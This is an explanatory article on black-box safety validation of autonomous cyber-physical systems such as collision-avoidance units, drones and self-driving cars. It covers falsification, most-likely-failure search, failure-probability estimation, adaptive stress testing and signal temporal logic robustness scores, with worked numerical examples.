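# Safety Validation of Black-Box Autonomous Systems: Goals, Metrics and Models of the Operating Domain

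## What is black-box safety validation, and why is it needed?

Black-box safety validation checks whether an autonomous system, such as an aircraft collision-avoidance unit or a self-driving car, meets a stated safety requirement under the conditions it will face in use. Testers run the system on many inputs, nearly always in a simulator, and watch for violations. They do not analyse its internal workings, either because they have no access to them or because they are too complicated for analysis to help. Engineers use the results to find and fix faults before deployment. Regulators and other outside assessors can use them to judge whether a system is fit to operate.

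Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which covers machines in which software and physical parts interact over time, such as robots, cars, aircraft and planetary rovers. The survey defines safety validation as investigating whether such a system adheres to a safety property in the domain where it operates. Testers may want to find any failure, find the most likely one, or estimate the probability of failure.

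### The parts of a validation problem

Two light aircraft are flying straight at each other at the same altitude, 16,000 feet apart and closing at 400 feet per second. One carries a collision-avoidance system that instructs its pilot to climb or descend. That unit is the *system under test*, and everything else is the *environment*, including the pilot, the sensors, the weather and the other aircraft, which aviation engineers call the intruder.

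The aircraft will meet in 40 seconds if they don't manoeuvre. A simulator can advance the encounter one second at a time and record the *state*, s_t, at each step. The state consists of the distance between the aircraft, the speed of each, and whether each is climbing. The sequence of states, s = [s_1, …, s_40], is the *state trajectory*.

The tester's means of influence are the *disturbances*. At each step the tester picks a disturbance x_t, which here might be a change in the intruder's rate of climb together with an error in the measured altitude. The full sequence of these choices is x. Corso and colleagues use the name "adversary" for whatever does the choosing, which in practice is a search algorithm. They hold the system and the rest of the environment fixed, so that the disturbances alone determine what happens:

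s = f(x)

Here f stands for a complete run of the simulator, and x contains all the randomness in the encounter. The same disturbances x always produce the same trajectory, so an engineer can replay a failure and study it. A probability distribution p(x) describes how often each x would occur in real flight.

The last component is the *safety property*, written ψ, a precise statement that some bad event does not happen. For aircraft, Corso and colleagues use the absence of a near mid-air collision, meaning that the two aircraft are never less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A trajectory that violates the safety property is a *failure*.

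Closing at 400 feet per second, the aircraft spend two and a half seconds within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the system must maintain 100 feet of vertical separation during that time. Suppose it orders a climb of 25 feet per second with 20 seconds to go. If the intruder holds its altitude, the aircraft pass 500 feet apart. If the intruder starts the same climb at the same moment, the vertical separation stays at zero, and the encounter ends in failure unless the system reverses its instruction in time. The safety of the same instruction depends on what the intruder does, which is why Corso and colleagues insist on validating the system and its environment together.

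A safety property, in the narrow sense used here, requires that a bad event never happen. Testing suits safety properties because a single recorded trajectory can refute one. A *liveness* property requires that a good event eventually happen, such as an aircraft reaching its destination. No finite recording can refute that, since the aircraft might still arrive later, so showing a liveness violation requires a formal argument.

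### Why these systems are hard to test

Many autonomous systems contain machine-learned components. No one wrote the rules these components follow, their safety properties may be poorly understood, and faults can emerge from their interactions with other parts that each work correctly. A tester therefore cannot identify the cases worth testing just by reading the design.

The system's surroundings also make validation difficult, because traffic, weather and human behaviour vary by chance and are hard to model. A test with a simulated intruder is less informative if the intruder behaves unrealistically.

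Time adds to the difficulty, because a failure of a moving machine is usually a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. If the intruder in the encounter above can only climb, fly level or descend each second, there are 3^40 possible disturbance sequences over 40 seconds, or about 12 billion billion. A computer simulating a million encounters every second would need about 385,000 years to try them all, even with one starting geometry, one intruder and no sensor noise.

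Failures are also harder to find when they are rare. Testers often validate a system late in development, after engineers have removed its obvious faults. If one encounter in a million still goes wrong, random testing will need about a million runs, on average, to find a single failure.

Simulation is the usual but incomplete answer to these pressures. Testing an unfinished system in the real world can be dangerous, and no one would run a million near-collisions with real aircraft. Corso (2021), in the Stanford doctoral thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, adds that road tests, flight tests and hand-written simulation scenarios all scale badly and may miss failures that no one foresaw. The methods in this field let an algorithm choose the disturbances instead, but every result is about the simulated system rather than the real one.

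### Origins and present use

Aviation engineers had organised the validation of flight software well before aircraft used machine learning. In 1991, a working group of AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory body, produced *Validation of Flight Critical Control Systems*. Software reliability engineering contributed the practice of testing a program on inputs in the proportions in which its users supply them, and researchers who test control systems contributed the search for inputs that violate a formally stated requirement. Black-box validation methods were then tested on aircraft collision avoidance. In 2015, Ritchie Lee and co-workers published adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely path to a collision, and applied it to an airborne collision-avoidance system.

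These definitions are also in current use outside aviation. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, adopt the survey's account of safety validation, including its three goals, for ships. Their system under test steers a vessel clear of traffic. The disturbances are the courses of two other ships, each of which can be given up to five new waypoints during a voyage, and failure is a collision involving the vessel under test. In the car industry, practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing, said they already use similar sampling techniques and named the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation. The subject also has a textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026). Corso, Robert Moss and Mykel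 Kochenderfer worked on both the textbook and the survey.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish validation from verification by what they check the product against. Under NASA's systems engineering guidance, they verify a product by checking that it meets each "shall" statement in the written requirements, and validate it by checking that it achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment. They can do either by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration.

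A system can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a specification might require a collision-avoidance system to issue an instruction at least 20 seconds before the aircraft would meet, and to command a climb or descent of at least 25 feet per second. In the encounter with the climbing intruder, the system meets both requirements and the aircraft still nearly collide. Verification against this specification would miss the problem because the flaw is in the requirements, but validation in a realistic airspace would reveal it.

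Computer scientists often use "verification" more strictly, to mean mathematical proof. Sitorus and colleagues explain that testing evaluates the system's behaviour on a finite selection of parameters and inputs, while verification proves that the property holds for every parameter and input in the permitted range. They also point out that verification researchers treat the search for counterexamples as a kind of simulation-based verification, while validation researchers treat it as one of their own goals. Corso and colleagues chose "validation" to stress that they test full-scale prototypes in simulated operating conditions.

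### White-box, gray-box and black-box access

A system is a *white box* if the tester can describe it analytically or in a formal modelling language. Under the survey's definition, a system is a *black box* if its model is unknown or "too complex to explicitly reason about". *Gray-box* systems lie in between. The label depends on what the tester understands as well as on the system itself. For example, the developers of a large neural network can read all its parameters but still have to treat it as a black box, because the parameters do not help them predict a crash.

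Secrecy is the other common reason. Shipbuilders assemble simulations from models that belong to different companies, and Sitorus and colleagues describe how each supplier can compile its model into machine code that hides the algorithm and exposes only inputs and outputs. The Stanford AI Lab describes a more extreme case in an introduction to the survey. Lee and co-workers tested the aircraft system without seeing the simulator's state at all. They could control only the seed of its random-number generator, the starting value that determines all later "random" events, and they still found failures. Outside assessors can work this way without asking a manufacturer to reveal its design.

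Restricted access narrows the choice of method. Some search algorithms build a failure step by step and require the position of every vehicle at each moment, so they cannot be used if the environment is also a black box.

### Why not prove the system safe?

A formal proof would be better than any number of tests. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that a proof covers every input in a specified region, while a test checks only one. For neural networks, the obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires.

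Many neural networks consist of simple units called ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit has two modes, so a network with n units has up to 2^n combinations of modes. ACAS Xu, a standard test case, is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn. Each network has five inputs and 300 units, so it has up to 2^300 combinations, or roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification programs rule out most of these in bulk, but the general verification problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every instance.

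Methods that need less computation find a range that is certain to contain the network's output but may be too wide. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x_1 and x_2 each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds those two results together. The x_2 terms cancel, so the output is 2x_1 and lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the range of each intermediate result, and not the connection between them, gives a range of −4 to 4. If safety requires an output below 3, the network is safe, but the method cannot confirm it. The excess width accumulates over many layers. More precise methods track such connections but need more memory, a practical limit that Vorobyov and Ilyushin try to relax by spreading the work over several processors.

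Proof has come further than the survey suggests when it remarks that networks with millions of parameters are generally out of reach. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by producing a counterexample. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters. However, most of the problems were narrow, such as whether an image classifier's answer stays the same when the pixels of one picture change slightly. One set of problems tested vision transformers, a more modern design of image classifier, which the proposers had deliberately shrunk to at most 76,000 parameters. For one image classifier trained specifically to make proofs easier, 14% of 10,000 such problems were still undecided after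 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification "an open problem".

Proving a property of a network also does not prove that the vehicle using it is safe. The ACAS Xu problems concern the advice a network gives for a set of aircraft positions at one instant, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of such decisions and on the behavior of the pilot, the airframe and the intruder. Some competition problems do include the machine's motion, but the control tasks in one such set have two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A car with cameras in city traffic is far more complex, and a proof about it would first require a mathematical model of the traffic.

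### What is given up without a proof

Black-box testing scales because it does not try to guarantee that the system has no failures. A failure it finds is real, at least in the simulator, and anyone can replay it. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the mistake of concluding that a model is robust because a search failed to find an input that makes it go wrong. The search tried only some of the inputs that this conclusion covers.

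The ship study shows how easily this goes wrong. Sitorus and colleagues trained three search algorithms to steer other ships into the path of the vessel under test, and ran each on the same 100 traffic situations. The best produced a collision in 68 of them, and the others in 58 and 54. In one situation, the two more successful algorithms found no collision because the pursuing ships kept to fairly straight courses and the vessel was much faster. An assessor who had run only the best algorithm would have recorded that situation as safe. The least successful algorithm caused a collision there by sending a ship out at a wide angle and then turning it sharply.

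The total number of collisions found also depends on how well the search algorithm is trained. When the team changed the vessel's avoidance rule so that it turned to port instead of starboard, the best algorithm's count fell from 68 to 19. After further training that included the new rule, the same algorithm caused collisions in 55 of the 100 situations. The ship was the same in both tests of the new rule, so the increase came from a better search, and the earlier count of 19 was weak evidence that the new rule was safer. Neither count measures the probability of a collision at sea, where other ships' waypoints are not chosen to cause one.

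More searching raises confidence, and Corso and colleagues would accept a system as safe if testers find no failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, or if the estimated probability of failure is low enough. Their colleagues at the Stanford AI Lab ask how sure one can be when no failure has turned up, but there is no general answer. Sometimes there is a separate reason to believe that no failure exists. In two of the 100 ship situations, all three search algorithms found no failure, and Sitorus and colleagues could explain why from the geometry. The other ships were too far away or too slow, or their possible courses never met the vessel's at the right time. This explanation uses some white-box reasoning, and it is better evidence of safety than a fourth search would have been.

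## What are the three goals of safety validation?

The three goals are to find a failure, to find the most likely failure, and to estimate the probability of failure. Corso and colleagues state each as a mathematical problem in terms of the disturbances x, the trajectory f(x), the safety property ψ and the distribution p(x). *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) calls p(x) the *operational likelihood model*.

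### Definitions and uses

*Falsification* is the search for any disturbances that cause a failure:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Here "∉ ψ" means that the trajectory violates the safety property. The result is a single counterexample, which engineers use to discover faults. Because p(x) does not appear in the formula, they can start before anyone has measured how often each disturbance occurs.

*Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failure with the highest likelihood:

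maximise p(x) over all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Looking for likely failures helps engineers choose what to fix first. Plain falsification is a poor guide because no system can prevent every failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. A search that controls the other car can nearly always produce such a crash, and engineers learn little from it. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) favors searching for likely failures for the same reason.

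*Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system fails:

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], with x drawn from p(x)

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the trajectory is a failure and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over operation. If there are finitely many possible conditions, P_fail is the sum of p(x) over the conditions in which the system fails. P_fail is the number that matters for acceptance and certification because an assessor can compare it with a limit. Moss and colleagues estimated it for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. In 2023 their work was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

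### A worked example

A delivery drone meets calm, moderate or strong wind with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Independently of the wind, it meets fog on one flight in ten. The drone fails whenever there is fog and the wind is moderate or strong. Multiplying the probabilities gives the likelihood of all six kinds of weather:

| Wind | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | 0.27 | 0.03 (fails) |
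| Strong | 0.09 | 0.01 (fails) |

The failure probability is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, or 40 in every 1,000 flights. The most likely failure is moderate wind with fog, with a probability of 0.03.

A falsification run might stop after finding that the drone fails in strong wind with fog. The engineers can start work on that fault, but they still don't know how often the drone fails. Until they test the other five conditions, P_fail could be anything from 0.01 to 1, and they know the lower figure only because they know p(x). When a disturbance is continuous, such as wind speed in metres per second, any single value has probability zero, so one counterexample doesn't even set a lower limit above zero. More counterexamples don't help if the search chooses its own tests. The method that Moss and colleagues developed found 571 failures in 999 tests of the runway detector, yet it estimated the failure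 probability at 0.0058.

Suppose the operator will accept a failure probability of 0.02, and the engineers have time for one repair. If they make the drone safe in strong wind with fog, the fault they happened to find first, P_fail drops to 0.03, which is still too high. If they fix moderate wind with fog instead, it drops to 0.01. These figures apply to one pattern of weather and would differ on a foggier route.

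### The failure distribution

If we keep only the failures and rescale their likelihoods to add up to one, we get the *failure distribution*:

p(x | failure) = p(x) / P_fail if x causes a failure, and 0 otherwise

The drone's most likely failure, in moderate wind with fog, makes up 0.03 / 0.04 = 75% of all failures, and failure in strong wind with fog makes up the other 25%.

A tester who knows this distribution can answer all three questions. Any sample from it is a counterexample, and its highest point is the most likely failure. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, point out that its denominator is the failure probability. A tester who knows both p(x) and p(x | failure) for any one failure can therefore divide the first by the second to get the failure probability.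 For example, 0.03 / 0.75 and 0.01 / 0.25 both give 0.04.

A collection of sampled failures is not enough to estimate the failure probability. If fog occurred on one flight in a thousand instead of one in ten, the drone's failure probability would be 0.0004, but the sampled failures would look the same, with three quarters still happening in moderate wind.

Testers also need to know how a system fails, not just its failure probability. Suppose one drone fails in every strong wind and another fails in every fog, and both have a failure probability of 0.1. The first may need stronger motors, and the second a better sensor. Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the design point*, make the same point about structural engineering, where two structures can have equal failure probabilities but break in different ways and with different severity. Moss and colleagues argue that a tester who estimates the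 failure probability achieves all three goals, which is true of methods like theirs that keep the failing inputs they find.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer show how to draw from the failure distribution one time step at a time. Let v(s) be the probability of eventually failing from state s. In each state, their sampler picks disturbance x with probability

p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s)

where s′ is the state that x leads to. Imagine that the drone's weather arrives in two steps, first the wind and then the fog. At the start v is 0.04. It falls to 0 if the wind is calm and rises to 0.1 if the wind is moderate or strong. The sampler therefore never picks calm wind. It picks moderate wind with probability 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.04 = 0.75 and strong wind with probability 0.25, and then it always picks fog. Every run fails, and the two failures occur in the right proportions. The catch is that the tester has to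 know v for every state in advance, and estimating it is the hard part.

### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing goes straight for the most-likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest total reward. The program chooses a disturbance at each time step of a simulation, and Lee and colleagues reward it as follows:

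- At each step before the end, it receives log p(x_t | s_t), the logarithm of the likelihood of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a constant, R_E, which is zero or positive.
- If the run ends without failure, it receives −d, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent given the state, so the likelihood of a run is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely.

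In the driving simulation that Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer built, at every step of 0.18 seconds, another car drives normally with probability 0.976, speeds up moderately with probability 0.01, or speeds up sharply with probability 0.001. The remaining probability covers braking, signalling and changes of intention. Over ten steps, a run with one moderate speed-up and nine normal steps scores 9 × ln 0.976 + ln 0.01, or about −4.8. A run with one sharp speed-up scores −7.1, and one with two moderate speed-ups scores −9.4. If all three runs end in a collision and R_E is zero, the program should select the run with the single moderate speed-up.

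The penalty for ending a run without a collision has to be large. A run in which the other car drives normally throughout scores about −0.2 before the penalty. If the cars end 3 metres apart and the penalty is 3, the total is −3.2, which is higher than the collision's −4.8, so the program would learn to let the other car drive normally. Lee and colleagues note that the gap between R_E and −d must be big enough for the program to seek failure first and likelihood second. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) adds a large constant to the penalty, set at 10,000 in an example where the system balances a pole on a moving cart. The penalty still includes the miss distance. In a pedestrian-crossing example, this encourages the program to move the pedestrian towards the car early in training, before the program has caused any collisions.

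Lee and colleagues also built a version that runs two systems side by side and rewards disturbances that make one fail but not the other. They used it to compare ACAS X, then a prototype collision-avoidance system, with its predecessor, TCAS. Developers can use the same method to check whether an update has introduced new faults.

The standard reward does not distinguish minor failures from disastrous ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), which tests the onboard software that predicts an aircraft's path, changes the reward to account for both severity and likelihood. This can affect which failure is fixed first. If the drone did ten times as much damage when it failed in strong wind as in moderate wind, the rarer strong-wind failure would cause more damage on average (0.01 × 10 = 0.1, compared with 0.03 × 1 = 0.03).

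### Why the search tends to find one kind of failure

This is partly because the objective is to find a single best answer. A perfect search of the drone's weather would return moderate wind with fog every time and never show that strong wind with fog is also dangerous.

The way these programs learn is also responsible. Once a program has found one way to cause a crash, small variations on it also score well, while finding a different kind of crash may require trying many runs that end safely and score badly. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method can get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Delecki and colleagues say that falsification methods, including adaptive stress testing, tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*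 (2024) describes a similar problem, *mode collapse*, in methods that use learned optimisation to sample failures.

This is only a tendency, since Koren and colleagues also report that stress testing found a variety of failures in ACAS X. But a search that gets stuck may miss even the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) compared two search methods and found that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network, could find likelier failures than Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible sequences. A tester who used only the tree search would have reported the wrong failure as the most likely. The variant of tree search that Lee and colleagues adapted does approach the best answer as the number of runs grows, but a tester can't know from that guarantee when to stop.

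### Is the most-likely failure typical?

Koren and colleagues value the most likely failure partly because its probability is an upper bound on the probability of each other failure. The total probability of failure, P_fail, can be higher. If N conditions cause failure and the most likely has probability p_max, then P_fail lies between p_max and N × p_max. For the drone, this gives a useful range of 0.03 to 0.06. For a sequence of 40 steps with three choices at each, N could be in the billions of billions, and the upper limit may well be greater than 1.

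Many unlikely failures can also be more probable in total than the most-likely failure. Suppose that in the driving simulation, a collision happens only if the other car speeds up sharply at one particular step out of ten or moderately at any two steps, and drives normally at all the others. The sharp speed-up has a probability of 0.0008 and is the most-likely failure. Each pair of moderate speed-ups has a probability of only 0.00008, but there are 45 possible pairs, with a total probability of 0.0037. Fixing the most-likely failure first would therefore eliminate only 18% of collisions.

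Structural engineers, who have long studied this problem, call the most likely failure the *design point*, and some of their standard methods estimate the probability of a collapse from the region around it. According to *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022), this region may not contribute most of the failure probability when there are very many variables. Alibrandi, Alani and Koh (2015), in *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis*, explain that random samples in a space with many dimensions fall far from the centre and gather in a thin shell.

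For example, suppose a vehicle experiences 100 independent gusts, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fails if they add up to more than 40. The most likely failure is a steady push of 0.4 at every step, because that reaches 40 with the smallest departures from zero. Its distance from the centre, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared gusts, is 4. Real failures also contain ordinary random variation, so they lie at a distance of about 10.8 and look like jagged noise with a slight positive bias.

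Even so, the steady push correctly identifies the cause, and in this simple case a calculation from the design point gives the correct failure probability, about 3 in 100,000. Alibrandi and colleagues find that such methods may work well in many problems with a large number of variables, but give no indication of how accurate their results are. An engineer looking at a single most likely failure may not know whether it points to the right cause, as in the gust example, or to a minor one, as in the speeding car example.

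Broccardo and Royset propose reporting a Mean Failure Point as well, in effect the average failure. An average can also mislead, because the average of several failures may not itself be a failure. Delecki and colleagues tested a controller that keeps a pendulum upright and found that disturbances could topple it to either side. Averaging a fall to the left with an equal fall to the right gives a pendulum that stays upright.

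### The effect of changing the scale

With continuous variables, p(x) is a density, meaning probability per unit of x. For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues report a likelihood of 0.02 for the most likely failure but estimate a total failure probability of 0.0058. These figures are compatible because 0.02 is a density per degree of approach angle and per nautical mile of distance. With distance in kilometres, it would be about 0.011.

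Switching from nautical miles to kilometres divides every density in that problem by the same number, so the most-likely failure stays the same. Other changes of scale can change which failure is most likely. Suppose a sensor fails to detect obstacles about 2 metres away, where the density is 0.01 per metre, and obstacles about 50 metres away, where it is 0.004 per metre. The failure at 2 metres is more likely because its density is higher. If the engineers record the natural logarithm of the distance instead, they must multiply each density by the distance. This gives 0.02 at 2 metres and 0.2 at 50 metres, so the failure at 50 metres becomes the more likely one, with ten times the density. The probability of meeting an obstacle between 49 and 51 metres away is about 0.008 on either scale.

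Statisticians face the same difficulty when they estimate a quantity by its most probable value. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) points out that a suitable change of variables can make any chosen value the most probable, whatever the data.

Even a change of units can change which failure trajectory has the higher density, because adaptive stress testing ends a run when a failure occurs and so compares runs of different lengths. For example, suppose one failure takes 10 steps with a density of 0.5 per metre at each, and another takes 12 steps with a density of 0.6. The products are about 0.001 and 0.002, so the longer run has the higher density. In centimetres, each step's density is a hundred times smaller, so the two extra steps shrink the longer run's product by an extra factor of 10,000, and the shorter run has the higher density.

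### Ranking faults under a fixed description

The usual reply is that engineers can agree on one description of the disturbances and keep to it. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) describes the dependence on scale as a subtle issue that goes away in a given application once someone divides the continuous variable into meaningful intervals. For instance, the probability that an obstacle is 45 to 55 metres away is the same on every scale.

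The choice of intervals still affects which failure is most likely. If the drone's engineers divided moderate wind into four equally likely bands, each band combined with fog would have a probability of 0.0075. Strong wind with fog, at 0.01, would then become the most-likely failure, even though the drone, the weather and the total failure probability of 0.04 had not changed. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) offers a version of the most probable value that is the same in every set of variables. It relies on a geometry for the space of possible values, and engineers would have to agree on that geometry for their disturbances.

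Engineers can avoid much of the problem by grouping failures that have the same cause and ranking the groups by their total probability. The four bands of moderate wind would then count as one fault with a probability of 0.03, and the 45 pairs of moderate speed-ups would count as one fault with a probability of 0.0037. Lee and colleagues suggest using software to categorize the failures that stress testing finds, which would help with the grouping. A careful ranking also requires estimating how often each kind of failure occurs, which involves some of the same work as estimating the failure probability.

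Searching for a single most likely failure takes less computation, and it gives engineers a specific, plausible case to examine. That failure is also a good starting point for a wider search. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) proposes training a program to produce failures near the peak of the failure distribution, then using them to start a random search that samples the distribution more widely.

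## How is a failure defined and scored?

All three goals depend on checking whether a trajectory violates the safety property ψ. Testers write ψ as a formula so that a computer can check thousands of simulations without a human judge. They usually also compute a score for each run, because pass or fail doesn't show how close a safe run came to failing or how much harm a failure did.

### Turning a sentence into a formula

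Corso and colleagues recommend formal languages for this job, and the one they describe as widely used is *signal temporal logic* (STL). It applies to quantities that a simulator records over time, such as speed or distance. The simplest STL formula compares a quantity with a limit, for example d_v ≥ 100, where d_v is the vertical separation of two aircraft in feet. Testers build longer formulas with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators for time:

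- *always* φ: φ holds at every moment in a stated interval.
- *eventually* φ: φ holds at some moment in the interval.
- φ₁ *until* φ₂: φ₂ holds at some moment in the interval, and φ₁ holds up to then.

For example, "climb instruction active *until* d_v ≥ 100, within 20 seconds" requires a collision-avoidance system to maintain its instruction until the aircraft are 100 feet apart vertically, and to achieve that separation in time. If d_h is the horizontal separation, the ban on near mid-air collisions becomes

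always not (d_h < 500 and d_v < 100)

which is equivalent to

always (d_h ≥ 500 or d_v ≥ 100)

The English requirement is more ambiguous than the formula. "Never within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically" could also mean two separate bans, one on each distance. Under that reading, an aircraft passing 1,000 feet overhead would count as a failure, because its horizontal separation falls to zero. Software that translates English requirements into STL has to handle such ambiguity. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a method that preserves the ambiguity instead of choosing one reading.

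A time limit can also make a liveness requirement testable. Corso and colleagues replace "the vehicle eventually reaches its goal" with "within 100 seconds, the distance to the goal falls below 10 feet", which a tester can check after 100 seconds.

### Robustness

*Robustness*, written ρ, is a number that shows how comfortably a trajectory satisfies a formula. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes it as roughly the distance by which the recorded signal could shift before the verdict changed. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it. A program calculates it from the inside of the formula outwards:

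- For "quantity ≥ c", ρ is the quantity minus c.
- For "not φ", ρ is the robustness of φ with its sign reversed.
- For "φ₁ and φ₂", ρ is the smaller of the two values.
- For "φ₁ or φ₂", ρ is the larger.
- For "always φ", ρ is the smallest value over the interval.
- For "eventually φ", ρ is the largest value over the interval.

"Until" combines these rules. For each moment at which φ₂ might hold, the program takes the smaller of φ₂'s value at that moment and φ₁'s lowest value up to then. It then keeps the largest of these results.

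Suppose a simulator records these separations, in feet, as two aircraft pass each other:

| Time (s) | d_h | d_v | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 800 | 150 | 300 | 50 | 300 |
| 39 | 400 | 130 | −100 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 0 | 110 | −500 | 10 | 10 |
| 41 | 400 | 90 | −100 | −10 | −10 |
| 42 | 800 | 70 | 300 | −30 | 300 |

The robustness is −10, because "or" takes the larger margin at each moment and "always" takes the smallest of those. The aircraft break the rule by 10 feet one second after they pass each other.

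If every vertical separation were 12 feet greater, the robustness would be 2 and the run would pass, even though the aircraft would have a near mid-air collision at 41.2 seconds, when they would be 480 feet apart horizontally and 98 feet apart vertically. The violation would not affect the score because it falls between two recordings. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states a theorem that the sign of the robustness always gives the right verdict, but the theorem holds only for the signal that the program evaluates.

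### Why robustness can misguide a search

Robustness guides a search algorithm, because a falling score means that the latest disturbances brought the system closer to failure. However, the score depends on the units.

Suppose a drone must always stay at least 2 metres from obstacles and keep at least 20% of its battery charge. If the software stores charge as a fraction, the battery margin can never exceed 0.8. Robustness is the smaller of the two margins, so the battery determines the score whenever the drone is more than 2.8 metres from an obstacle. A search could bring the drone from 30 metres to 3 metres from a wall without changing the score. If the software stored charge as a percentage, the distance would often determine the score instead.

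The usual remedy is to *normalise* each margin by dividing it by the range of its variable. If distances range over 20 metres, a drone 5 metres from a wall has a margin of 3/20 = 0.15. With half its charge left, its battery margin is 0.3, so the wall margin is smaller and now determines the score. Normalising changes how the search ranks runs, but it doesn't turn any pass into a failure. Corso and colleagues point out that testers may not know the ranges in advance, and describe an alternative by Zhang and co-workers, who score each variable separately and use a bandit algorithm to choose which score to work on next. A bandit algorithm learns by trial which option works best.

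Robustness is also abrupt, because it depends on a single worst moment. If a flight has two close approaches, with margins of 10 and 11 feet, a disturbance that cuts the second margin to 10.5 feet leaves the robustness at 10. The search gets no credit for that progress. A common smooth substitute for the minimum of two margins a and b is

−(1/k) × ln(e^(−ka) + e^(−kb))

where the tester chooses k. With k = 1, the score in this example falls from 9.69 to 9.53, so the improvement becomes visible. But the substitute is always lower than the true minimum. Two safe margins of 0.2 feet give a score of −0.49, which looks like a failure. Raising k to 10 corrects the sign, at 0.13, but makes the score more abrupt again. A tester can avoid this trade-off by using the smooth score to guide the search and the exact one to decide whether a run failed.

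### Other scores for a single run

For collision avoidance, many testers use *miss distance*, the smallest separation during the run. It is easy to calculate but ignores speed. A car that passes one metre from a cyclist gets the same score at 10 miles per hour as at 60.

*Time to collision* (TTC) accounts for speed. When one vehicle follows another, TTC is the gap between them divided by the closing speed, assuming neither changes speed. A truck closing on a car at 10 metres per second from 12 metres away has a TTC of 1.2 seconds. Testers usually report the lowest value in a run but disagree about which values are dangerous. *AgentDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, uses limits of 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event and 1 second for a near miss. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) gives 1.5 seconds as a common threshold.

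The *deceleration rate to avoid a crash* (DRAC) measures how hard the following vehicle must brake. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, DRAC is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. The truck, closing at 10 metres per second from 12 metres away, therefore needs to brake at 100/24, or about 4.2 metres per second squared. A truck closing at 2 metres per second from 2.4 metres away has the same TTC of 1.2 seconds but needs only about 0.8 metres per second squared.

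Neither measure detects every danger. If a truck follows 3 metres behind a car at the same speed, the closing speed is zero, so there is no finite TTC and DRAC is zero, although the truck will hit the car if the car brakes sharply. The simple TTC formula also assumes that both vehicles travel along one line. Salah and colleagues describe a two-dimensional version for turning and crossing traffic, which predicts the area each vehicle will cover and finds the first overlap. They conclude that no single measure is valid everywhere.

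In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied several of these scores to a commercial self-driving truck. They simulated a car cutting in ahead of the truck and added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. A program trained to produce dangerous errors generated 300 runs, of which nine ended in collision. Ten more were near misses, with a minimum TTC below 1.5 seconds. Warner and colleagues classed four of the collisions as unavoidable because DRAC exceeded 7 metres per second squared, more than the truck's brakes could deliver. They attributed the other five to the planner, the software that chooses the truck's path.

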